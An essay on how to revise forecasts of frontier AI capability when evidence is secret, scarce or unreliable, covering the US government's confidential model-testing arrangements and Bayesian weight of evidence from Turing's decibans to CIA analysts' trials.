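# Updating forecasts of AI capability under secrecy and sparse evidence

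## What is secret, scarce or unreliable in the evidence on AI capability

Forecasting AI capability means estimating what the best AI systems can do now and what they will be able to do later. A capability here is something a system can do when a competent person sets it up for the task, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software or planning the synthesis of a chemical. Forecasters often don't know what the best systems can do now, because the people who know most about this work for a few companies and, increasingly, for security agencies, and both have reasons to keep it secret.

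Frontier developers are the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Outsiders learn about these models largely from benchmark results and system cards. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models get comparable scores. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release, describing the tests it ran, the results and the risks it found. The developer decides what goes into the card.

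A forecaster's prior is the probability she gives to a claim before she sees a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Suppose her prior is 30% that some developer has an unreleased model able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A newspaper then quotes unnamed employees who describe such a model, and she moves to a posterior of 45%. The hard part is deciding how far to move. Whether she should end up at 32%, 45% or 80% depends a good deal on what is wrong with the evidence.

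### Withheld, missing and mistaken evidence

Some evidence on AI capability exists, but its holders keep it secret. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It has continued testing since, but in June the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments. Outside forecasters therefore know that newer results exist, and roughly when CAISI produced them, but only officials in Washington can see what they are.

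Other evidence barely exists for anyone, such as evidence about AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out many steps with little human prompting. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, cited the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor on the lack of any standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight. If every developer released its in-house tests, outsiders would still have no common measurement, because each test is built differently.

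Evidence that anyone can read may still be wrong, and two kinds of error make models look better than they are. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, described one in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying that models learn and "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. They do better on those particular questions without an equal gain in the skill the questions were meant to measure. Scale AI sells tests whose questions stay private, so Fenkell has a commercial interest in saying this, but overfitting is a familiar problem in machine learning. Kapoor's flight-booking example illustrates the other error. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will count the run as a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

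The same piece of evidence can be secret, scarce and unreliable. A developer's score for an unreleased model may be secret, may come from one run of one test, and may be too high because the test questions were in the training data. These problems are still worth distinguishing, because publishing the score would remove only the secrecy.

### What developers tell and what they keep

Developers publish benchmark scores and system cards mostly when they release a model, so the public record lags behind the systems inside the companies. Before a general release, some outsiders can also know much more about a model than others. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its Mythos model as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, declined to release it publicly, gave access to a group of approved organisations and briefed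 senior US officials. Those organisations could try the model on their own problems, while everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

Independent testing only partly narrows this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promoted the work of outside evaluation firms, but, as the Associated Press pointed out, a developer can limit what those firms see or choose not to use them at all. Government testing may also reveal little to the public. According to the CBS News article *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results of government reviews, or even disclose whether a company took part. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive", but forecasters can't learn from his remark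 what the reviewers found.

### What the US government can see

The government's access to unreleased models began with agreements between CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that some of CAISI's evaluations had covered unreleased models, that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, and that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. The reduced safeguards matter for measuring capability because a model that refuses to write an attack program reveals little about whether it could write one.

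Even with access, the government may not have some of the measurements that outsiders imagine are in its files. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that it lacks the staff and computing power that the big companies have.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies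 also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and can give the government access to it under nondisclosure terms. The order rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Under the access clause, developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. General release can come later, so officials may see a model well over a month before the public does. The classified process concerns cyber capabilities, so even a forecaster with a security clearance has no reason to think she would learn from it how well models do biology or AI research.

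The arrangement's coverage is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. It also said gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also made no provision for public transparency about testing. The secrecy therefore predates June 2026, although CAISI was free to publish until then and did so.

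Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party in a position to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do classified work, assess the evaluation standards. Her objection matters to forecasters because a leak or an official hint from the classified process comes from people with unusually good access, but whose method no outside expert has checked.

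### When CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI's halt on publishing its model assessments dates from early June. A Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, appeared in the week after Trump signed the order. It described officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, telling CAISI to stop publishing the assessments. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, covered the same instruction on 10 June. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress "started asking why" in August. Such accounts can leave the impression that the halt began then. The Journal relied on unnamed people for the instruction, but the later questions from Congress support the basic fact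 that the reports had stopped.

A smaller sign came in May, when White House officials had CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same people. The June instruction was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. The agencies finished the framework by the beginning of August, but three months later the Associated Press found that CAISI was still silent.

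A CAISI partner can still publish test scores, and work on testing methods still reaches the public. In late October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, and gave results for roughly 30 frontier models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best model. On 24 November NIST invited comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.) Neither publication is a CAISI assessment of a particular new model, which is what forecasters lost in June.

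If the assessments resume, they may differ from the earlier ones. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A forecaster would have to consider both possibilities before giving a new CAISI report as much weight as the old ones.

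### The documents the White House would not release

The testing framework is confidential too. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act. The group sued on 1 September for the framework's contents, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released a first batch of 132 pages within two weeks but redacted nearly everything of substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in it beyond the names of two officials.

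The administration refused on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, gives the fullest description in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and its index of the records. The government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds. One of the records is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July.

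The index lists 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Nearly all are emails to AI developers. If the summary is accurate, officials were treating at least one model as covered before the framework was complete, and the process was operating by the summer. The model's identity and score remain unknown.

### What the NSA had and what it wanted

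Security agencies do not see everything that is hidden from the public. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency was talking to developers to gain "access to all the models" on the market, so it presumably lacked some of them. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* notes that he did not confirm whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether companies had begun to use the voluntary arrangement. Agencies can also lose access they already have. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that sections of the agency had lost a model they had been using.

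The White House has excluded open-weight models from the testing programme. Anyone can download and alter these models' internal parameters, and outsiders with enough computing power can test them. The programme's secrecy therefore applies to closed models, which outsiders can examine only on the developer's terms.

By December 2026, each developer knew its own models well and its rivals' unreleased ones poorly, officials had seen some unreleased models, and the public had system cards, benchmarks and scattered remarks. Secrecy, scarcity and unreliability call for different corrections, so a forecaster can't apply a single discount to all this evidence. When someone withholds evidence, she should ask how likely they would be to keep quiet if the capability existed, and how likely if it did not. When there is hardly any evidence to withhold, she should stay close to her prior and keep her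 range of estimates wide. The more likely evidence is to be wrong, the less it should change her forecast, and if the errors tend to run in one direction, she should correct for that as well.

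## Weight of evidence: how far a finding should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as likely it is to appear if a claim is true as if the claim is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, nothing else about the evidence affects how far a forecast should move. A forecaster who reads a newspaper report and moves from 30% to 45% is treating the ratio as about 2. A move to only 32% would imply a ratio of 1.1, which makes the report nearly worthless as evidence, and a move to 80% would imply a ratio above 9.

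### From Bayes' theorem to a sum

Write H for a hypothesis, not-H for the claim that it is false, and E for a piece of evidence. P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. There are two ways to calculate the probability that H and E are both true, and they must agree:

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whatever the truth about H, and it is hard to judge. Fortunately it drops out. The theorem also holds for not-H, with the same P(E) at the bottom, so dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H leaves

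P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% corresponds to odds of 1/4 and 50% to odds of 1. In words, then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition. With base-10 logarithms, multiplied by ten to give convenient numbers,

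10 log₁₀(posterior odds) = 10 log₁₀(prior odds) + 10 log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the weight of evidence, measured in decibans. Evidence of zero decibans does not change the probability of H, and a hypothesis with odds of zero decibans has a probability of 50%.

| Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | A prior of 20% becomes | A prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −10 | 2% | 9% |
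| 1/4 | −6 | 6% | 20% |
| 1/2 | −3 | 11% | 33% |
| 5/4 | +1 | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | +3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | +6 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | +10 | 71% | 91% |
| 100 | +20 | 96% | 99% |

The number of percentage points a forecast moves depends on the prior. Six decibans raise either prior in the table by 30 points, but they raise a prior of 1% only to about 4%.

### Decibans and the naval Enigma

Alan Turing devised this way of scoring evidence at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, dated the work to 1940 or 1941 in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979).

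The target was the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. Its operators chose three wheels from a set of eight and put them in order, which allowed 336 arrangements. That was too many for the Bombes, the electromechanical machines that Bletchley used to search for settings. Turing got round this with Banburismus, which *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes as a statistical method for determining the right-hand wheel.

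Codebreakers slid one intercepted message along another and counted the places where both had the same letter. If the machine had enciphered the two stretches from the same position, about one letter in 17 matched. Otherwise, about one in 26 did. Each match therefore favoured that alignment by a likelihood ratio of 26/17, or about 1.8 decibans, and each mismatch counted about 0.1 decibans against it. The real scoring also took account of runs of matching letters. Each letter was weak evidence, but over a long overlap the scores could add up to a strong case. Hut 8, the naval section, relied on the method for more than two years and dropped it in September 1943, when there were enough new Bombes to do without it.

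Turing called a factor of ten a "ban" and a tenth of a ban a "deciban" because the clerks entered their scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury. I. J. Good thought a deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence a person can perceive.

*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, shows how the adding works by asking whether a certain man died of heart failure. Turing uses facts he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1/4, or −6 decibans. The man died in his bed, as do two thirds of men who die of heart failure but only a quarter of other men, which adds 4.3. His father died of heart failure, which adds 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that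 he died of heart failure.

He could add the three scores only because he assumed the facts were independent of one another, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who don't. Two newspaper articles quoting the same employee would not be independent, so their scores could not be added this way.

### Why the logarithm of this ratio

Good kept writing about the idea until 2003. For the first few decades he had to hide where it came from. Zabell notes that in his 1950 book, Good presented the unit as borrowed from the bels and decibels of acoustics, without mentioning Banbury.

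In his later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good argues that no other measure will work. He requires that the weight depend only on how probable the evidence is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false, and that the prior and the weight together determine the posterior. A measure can meet both conditions only if it is a function of the likelihood ratio. If weights must also add together, the function has to be a logarithm.

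Good rejected the change in probability as a measure of evidence because equal changes can require evidence of very different strength. Moving from 50% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of 3. Moving from 75% to 100% is also a change of 25 points, but it takes evidence that could not have occurred if the hypothesis were false.

For mental arithmetic, he recommended remembering that a ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, 4 is about 6, 5 is about 7, 8 is about 9, 10 is 10, and 20 is about 13.

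### An unreleased model five points ahead

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Let H be the hypothesis that some developer has an unreleased model at least 5 ECI points above the best public one. Suppose a forecaster gives H a prior of 20%, which is odds of 1/4, or about −6 decibans. The 20% and all later figures in this example are illustrative; a real prior would start from how often developers have had such a lead.

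A newspaper then quotes unnamed employees of one developer, who describe an internal model far better than anything on sale. She thinks there was a 40% chance of such a report if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false. The ratio is 4, so the weight is +6 decibans. The sum is now zero, so she should give H a probability of 50%.

The 10% needs more care than it usually gets, because H can be false in very different ways. There may be no unreleased model ahead of the public ones at all. Or there may be one that is ahead by less than 5 points, in which case its developer's staff may still be excited enough to talk. If she splits the remaining 80% of her prior evenly between these two possibilities, her figures might look like this:

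| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the report | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 5 points or more (H) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Smaller lead | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| No lead | 40% | 4% | 10% |

The report is ten times as likely under H as under "no lead", but only two and a half times as likely under H as under "smaller lead". It nearly rules out the developers having nothing in reserve, but it is much weaker evidence of how big the reserve is. A forecaster who compared H only with "no lead" would add 10 decibans to her prior instead of 6 and end at 71%. People can easily make this mistake with a leak because they tend to ask whether it would have happened "if there were nothing to it".

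H combines several hypotheses, since it covers a lead of 5 points as well as a lead of 15. Its likelihood ratio is the average of the ratios for those hypotheses, each weighted by its share of H's prior probability. Zabell sets out this theorem, which comes from Good's 1950 book. If three quarters of H's 20% prior probability belongs to leads of 5 to 8 points, with a ratio of 3, and the other quarter to larger leads, with a ratio of 7, then H's ratio is 4.

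Nobody will think of every alternative explanation. Turing warned codebreakers always to allow for "other theories not yet suggested". The employees might be describing several existing models working together, or a model that excels at one task and is ordinary at the rest. If the forecaster had not thought of these possibilities when she chose 10%, that figure was probably too low. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) makes a similar point about trials, suggesting that when the evidence strongly favors guilt, it may be time to consider whether someone has framed the accused.

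### How often good evidence misleads

Turing also found a curious property of likelihood ratios. If a hypothesis is false, the expected likelihood ratio in its favour is exactly 1. The proof takes two lines. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible outcomes, each with some chance of occurring if H is false. Then the ratio, averaged over what happens when H is false, is

Σ P(Eᵢ | not-H) × P(Eᵢ | H) / P(Eᵢ | not-H)

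= Σ P(Eᵢ | H) = 1

Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so its ratio in favour of loading is 2. Any other number has a ratio of 4/5. If the die is fair, the average ratio is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1. On average, five throws in six correctly count against loading, and the other wrongly counts for it, but more strongly.

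Forecasters can use the theorem to check their own numbers. In the newspaper example, the report has a ratio of 4, so its absence must have a ratio of 60% to 90%, or 2/3, to make the average 1 when H is false (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3). A week without such a report should lower the forecast from 20% to about 14%. If a forecaster raises her forecast when a report appears but leaves it unchanged when none does, her likelihoods are inconsistent, and her forecast will tend to drift upwards whether or not H is true.

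The theorem also implies that a ratio of 20 or more in favour of a false hypothesis can turn up at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average ratio would exceed 1. This is reassuring for one test of one hypothesis, but less so when forecasters read hundreds of leaks a year and remember the striking ones.

Weaker evidence misleads far more often. When many small pieces of evidence add up, their total weight roughly follows a bell curve. Turing showed that the curve's standard deviation, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its mean. If a body of evidence is expected to yield 16 decibans in favour of the truth, a likelihood ratio of about 40, there is still a one-in-six chance that it will yield less than 4. Evidence with an expected yield of 6 decibans will point to the wrong conclusion about one time in five.

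### Keynes's other sense of "weight"

The economist John Maynard Keynes had used the word differently, to mean the amount of relevant evidence, regardless of which side it supports. In a chapter of his 1921 treatise on probability, reprinted as *The Weight of Arguments* (1978), he observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but "will always increase its 'weight'".

Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, can both put H at 50% with very different amounts of evidence. Both begin at −6 decibans. Ana has read one newspaper report, worth +6. Ben has seen a leaked test score (+10), an official's remark (+7) and an employee's hints (+5). He has also heard a former employee's denial (−7) and noticed that the developer's newest public model looks like its best effort (−9). Ben's evidence also comes to +6. If you ignore the signs when adding the weights, however, Ana has 6 decibans of evidence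 and Ben has 38.

Good suggested that sum to quantify Keynes's idea, though he thought the idea "crummy" and compared it to weighing the paper on which the evidence is printed. He was right that the sum has no place in the formula. A new report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move both Ana and Ben to 80%.

But the same report will often have a different ratio for each of them. We can put numbers on Keynes's comparison of two urns. If you know that an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, the chance of drawing white is 50%, and it is still 50% after you have drawn a white ball and put it back. If you know nothing about the mixture and think every proportion equally likely, the chance also starts at 50%, but drawing one white ball raises it to 67%. Ben is closer to the person who knows the mixture. He has already heard much of what the next reporter is likely to find, so he will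 probably learn less from the next report.

Ana therefore has more reason than Ben to expect her 50% to change, and more reason to look for further evidence before anyone acts on it. Keynes was unsure how important weight was, and philosophers still don't agree on how to measure it. In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) defends measuring it by how imprecise the probability is. On that approach, Ana might report a range from 25% to 75%, and Ben one from 40% to 60%.

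### When the likelihoods are guesses

The main objection to this method is that the numbers are made up. Turing's codebreakers got their rates of one in 17 and one in 26 by counting letters in old messages. Nobody has counted how often employees tell newspapers about a model that is five points ahead, or about one that isn't, so a forecaster who multiplies two guesses and announces 50% may only be presenting a hunch as a measurement.

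Turing also guessed, and said so. In one of his problems, three messages in an unfamiliar cipher all have the letters VG in the same two places, and he wants to know whether this is a rule of the cipher. He puts the prior probability of such a rule at 1 in 5,000,000, a figure based partly on what he called "a complete guess". The three messages provide about 85 decibans of evidence, which leaves odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. The odds would still be 6 to 1 if his prior were ten times too high, so evidence this strong can outweigh a bad guess. Leaks and hints about AI models usually provide only a few decibans, so the critics are right that the quality of the guess matters a great deal in those cases.

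A forecaster needs only the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. This helps because no one can estimate the chance that a particular newspaper would print particular words on a particular day, which is tiny under any hypothesis. Good noted the same difficulty in court cases, where the separate probabilities are often extremely small, and argued that people find it easier to judge how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

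Writing down the ratio also helps two people find where they disagree. Suppose Carl shares Ana's prior of 20% but ends at 27% after reading the same article. His ratio must be 1.5, while hers was 4. If they agree that employees would probably talk about a real breakthrough, they must disagree about how often employees talk up ordinary progress. They can investigate that by checking how earlier boasts turned out.

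Forecasters can often put an upper limit on a likelihood ratio even when they can't estimate it. If there was at least a 10% chance of the report with H false, the ratio cannot be above 10, because the probability of the report with H true is at most 100%. With a prior of 20%, that caps the posterior at 71%. Anyone who claims 90% based on this report alone has to defend either a much higher prior or a much lower rate of false alarms.

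The range widens quickly when the forecaster is less sure of both the prior and the ratio. If the prior could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the ratio anywhere from 2 to 8, the posterior could be anywhere from 18% to 77%. Good disliked such intervals because their end points are arbitrary and less plausible than the values in the middle. He preferred to treat each uncertain weight as a bell curve, which a forecaster can set by estimating a range that has a 50% chance of containing the right value. Suppose Ana's ranges are −8 to −4 decibans for her prior and +4 to +8 for the report. If her errors in the two are independent, the posterior has a 50% chance of being between about 34% and 66%.

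These ranges are also guesses, and a forecaster who wants a particular answer can choose them to suit. This is harder if she writes down her likelihoods for every possible outcome before the evidence arrives, and checks that the likelihood ratios average 1 when H is false. If she writes down no numbers and moves from 30% to 45%, she has still used a ratio of about 1.9, but nobody, including her, can ask whether it was reasonable.

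## How intelligence analysts used Bayes' theorem

Between 1967 and 1976, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried assigning numerical likelihoods to evidence and combining them with Bayes' theorem. They did this for evidence about Soviet missiles in Cuba, a possible Soviet attack on China and the risk of war in the Middle East. Much of their evidence resembled what outsiders have on unreleased AI models: second-hand reports, official statements and expected events that had not happened.

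### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence began its tests of Bayes' theorem with the Cuban missile crisis, whose outcome was already known. It worked out what an analyst using the theorem would have concluded from the evidence available in 1962. The test, which Zlotnick described in *A Theorem for Prediction*, compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would stop short of that, despite the surge in its military aid in the summer of 1962.

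The team set the odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against the missiles, a probability of about 9%. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles abroad. Agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles, but aerial photography had not confirmed any of them. The team then gave each later piece of evidence a likelihood ratio. The odds against missiles fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. The forecast rose by about 5 decibans in eight months and by nearly 5 more in three weeks. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

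The team also estimated the chance that each item was accurate and raised the likelihood ratio to that power, which in decibans means multiplying the weight by that chance. One source claimed that a well-connected Cuban, perhaps Che Guevara, had called the NATO countries a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and predicted that Cuba would be the belt's buckle by September. The team thought such talk was 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they weren't, but gave the reports a 50% chance of being accurate, which cut their weight from 1.8 decibans to 0.9. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted about 0.6 decibans against missiles.

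The exponent is a reasonable shortcut for weak evidence like this, but not for strong evidence. If there is a 50% chance that someone invented a report, and an invented report carries no information, then the report can't raise a forecast of 50% above 75%, however damning it would be if true. The exponent would let a strong enough report raise the forecast further.

Refugee sightings of missiles were also difficult to use, because an analyst who rated their accuracy would be judging whether there were missiles in Cuba, the question he was trying to answer. Zlotnick set aside whether the sightings were true and asked how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were on the way than if they were not.

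The team counted events rather than reports, so that five accounts of one event did not count five times. This left few items, so the starting odds dominated the result. If the team had started at 50 to 1 against missiles, the same evidence would have left the odds at 5 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick admitted this, and thought an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds. That is good advice for published forecasts based on thin evidence, because readers can apply the shift to their own priors.

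He also noted that the mid-September figure agreed with the official estimate at the time, which judged the missiles unlikely. But the people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome, so the rapid shift in early October is weak evidence that the method would have given a warning in 1962.

### Old promises and presidential warnings

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper he presented in 1970, Zlotnick used Cuba again to explain why the likelihoods are hard to judge. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An analyst might count this against the missile hypothesis, but governments change their minds, so a promise made in July should count for less by October. Analysts therefore have to keep reassessing old evidence. AI forecasters have to do the same, because a developer's remark about its best internal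 model can be out of date within months.

President Kennedy's warnings against putting missiles in Cuba were harder to handle. Kennedy was more likely to issue them if missiles were coming, which would raise the odds, but the warnings might also deter the Soviet leaders, which would lower the odds. An unthinking user of the formula would consider only the first effect. Zlotnick suggested that in such cases the analyst should imagine that the odds were even before the warning and estimate what they would be after it. The formula multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, so when the starting odds are 1, the analyst's estimate equals the ratio.

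He also explained why evidence often looks ambiguous just before a crisis breaks. Suppose a large country has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out the possibility that the large country means no harm, so the only remaining alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion. The troop movements are almost as likely under that alternative, so the ratio is close to 1, even though the troops look like a clear sign of invasion in hindsight. The newspaper leak about an unreleased model was weak evidence of a five-point lead for the same reason, since a smaller lead could also have produced it.

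### Edwards's division of labour

In these trials the analysts judged one item of evidence at a time, and a formula combined their judgments. The idea came from Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), he proposed that experts estimate likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them, because he thought people were decent at judging a single item but poor at combining many.

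His team first tried to estimate the probability of each item of evidence under each hypothesis, but could not, because irrelevant details kept affecting the estimates. For example, a report that a cake at a diplomatic reception was decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than a report that mentions only candied flowers, whether or not a war is coming. The type of flower does not change the likelihood ratio, so the team asked for ratios instead.

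The case for using a computer rested on experiments with poker chips. Edwards and his colleague Lawrence Phillips told people that a bag held either 60% blue chips and 40% red or the reverse. They drew chips at random, putting each one back, and asked for the probability that the bag was mostly blue. When blue draws outnumbered red ones by 25, people said 80% to 90%, although the right answer was above 99.99%.

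Edwards then tried something closer to intelligence work. He trained 34 students in an invented history of the world up to 1975 and gave them 18 scenarios, each with 60 radar, satellite and intelligence reports. After every report, the students compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. One group gave likelihood ratios, which a computer combined. The other groups kept track of the evidence in their heads and stated odds, a probability or a fair price for insurance against the war. The table shows what these other groups typically concluded about a war when the computer reached a given probability.

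| Computer, from people's ratios | People stating odds | People stating a probability | People pricing insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 66% |
| 95% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| 5% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 1% | 8% | 11% | 13% |

Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, called this failure to revise opinions as far as the evidence justifies "conservatism".

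The scenarios had no true answer, so the table shows only that the computer reached more extreme conclusions from the same reports, not that those conclusions were right. Small errors in the ratios could also make its conclusions more extreme. As an illustration, if 20 reports each deserved a ratio of 1.2 but someone gave each of them 1.4, the combined ratio would be about 840 instead of 38. The researchers had also made the reports as unrelated to one another as they could, which suits a method that multiplies their ratios.

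Experiments with a correct answer to check against are more convincing. The poker-chip experiment is one, and Phillips ran a harder one in which the combined ratios were roughly right while people's own running odds were far too cautious. But in a complicated bombing exercise at another laboratory, combining people's likelihoods by formula did slightly worse than asking them for the final probability.

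In a follow-up with 11 of the students, Edwards let some of them see the computer's running total as they worked. Those students moved the total only about two thirds as far as the students who couldn't see it. He suspected they were partly choosing ratios to produce the total they wanted.

### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

In August 1969 several US intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. The CIA used the scare to test the Bayesian method on evidence as it came in. Fisk reported the results in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* in 1972. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six offices gave their probabilities for an attack in September. Two said 20%, and the others said 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

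Every week in September, each analyst gave a new probability of an attack in the usual way, without Bayes' theorem, and listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged these events into a master list. Each analyst then estimated whether each event had really happened, how likely it was if an attack was coming, and how likely it was if not. A modified version of Bayes' theorem used these answers to produce a second probability for each analyst, which became the prior for the next week.

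The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of an attack had always been lower than the one they gave directly, and so closer to the truth. For the sixth, who started at 85%, it had always been higher.

Fisk was right not to conclude that the method forecasts better. All six analysts were forecasting the same outcome, and any procedure that lowered probabilities would have looked good that month. The hypothesis was also loosely defined. He describes it variously as a strike on China's nuclear facilities, a major offensive, a nuclear attack and a war, which are not equally likely. Two analysts could have given different probabilities because they had different events in mind.

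He thought the method's value lay in being "a kind of accounting system". Before the experiment, analysts would accuse one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

### A finance minister's remark

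The CIA's Office of Political Research began using Bayes' theorem in regular reports in the mid-1970s. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series of these reports, on North Vietnam, on China and the Soviet Union, and on the Middle East. The Middle East analysts considered four hypotheses about the next 30 days: that Syria planned to attack Israel, that Israel planned to attack an Arab state, that Egypt planned to renounce its disengagement agreement, or that none of the three countries planned major hostilities. Most analysts initially gave the last hypothesis a probability of 70% to 95%.

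At the start of each round, the analysts submitted any evidence they thought relevant. A coordinator combined it into a single list, and by the next day each analyst had privately estimated how likely each item was under each hypothesis. The office calculated each analyst's results separately and published them in a graph, with the evidence.

Schweitzer's worked example has two hypotheses. An analyst gives a probability of 0.1 to an Israeli plan to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is in a state of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the probability of this remark at 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.8 if it is not. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives

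attack: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

no attack: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The revised probability of an attack is the first product divided by the sum of the two:

0.099 / (0.099 + 0.72) = 0.12

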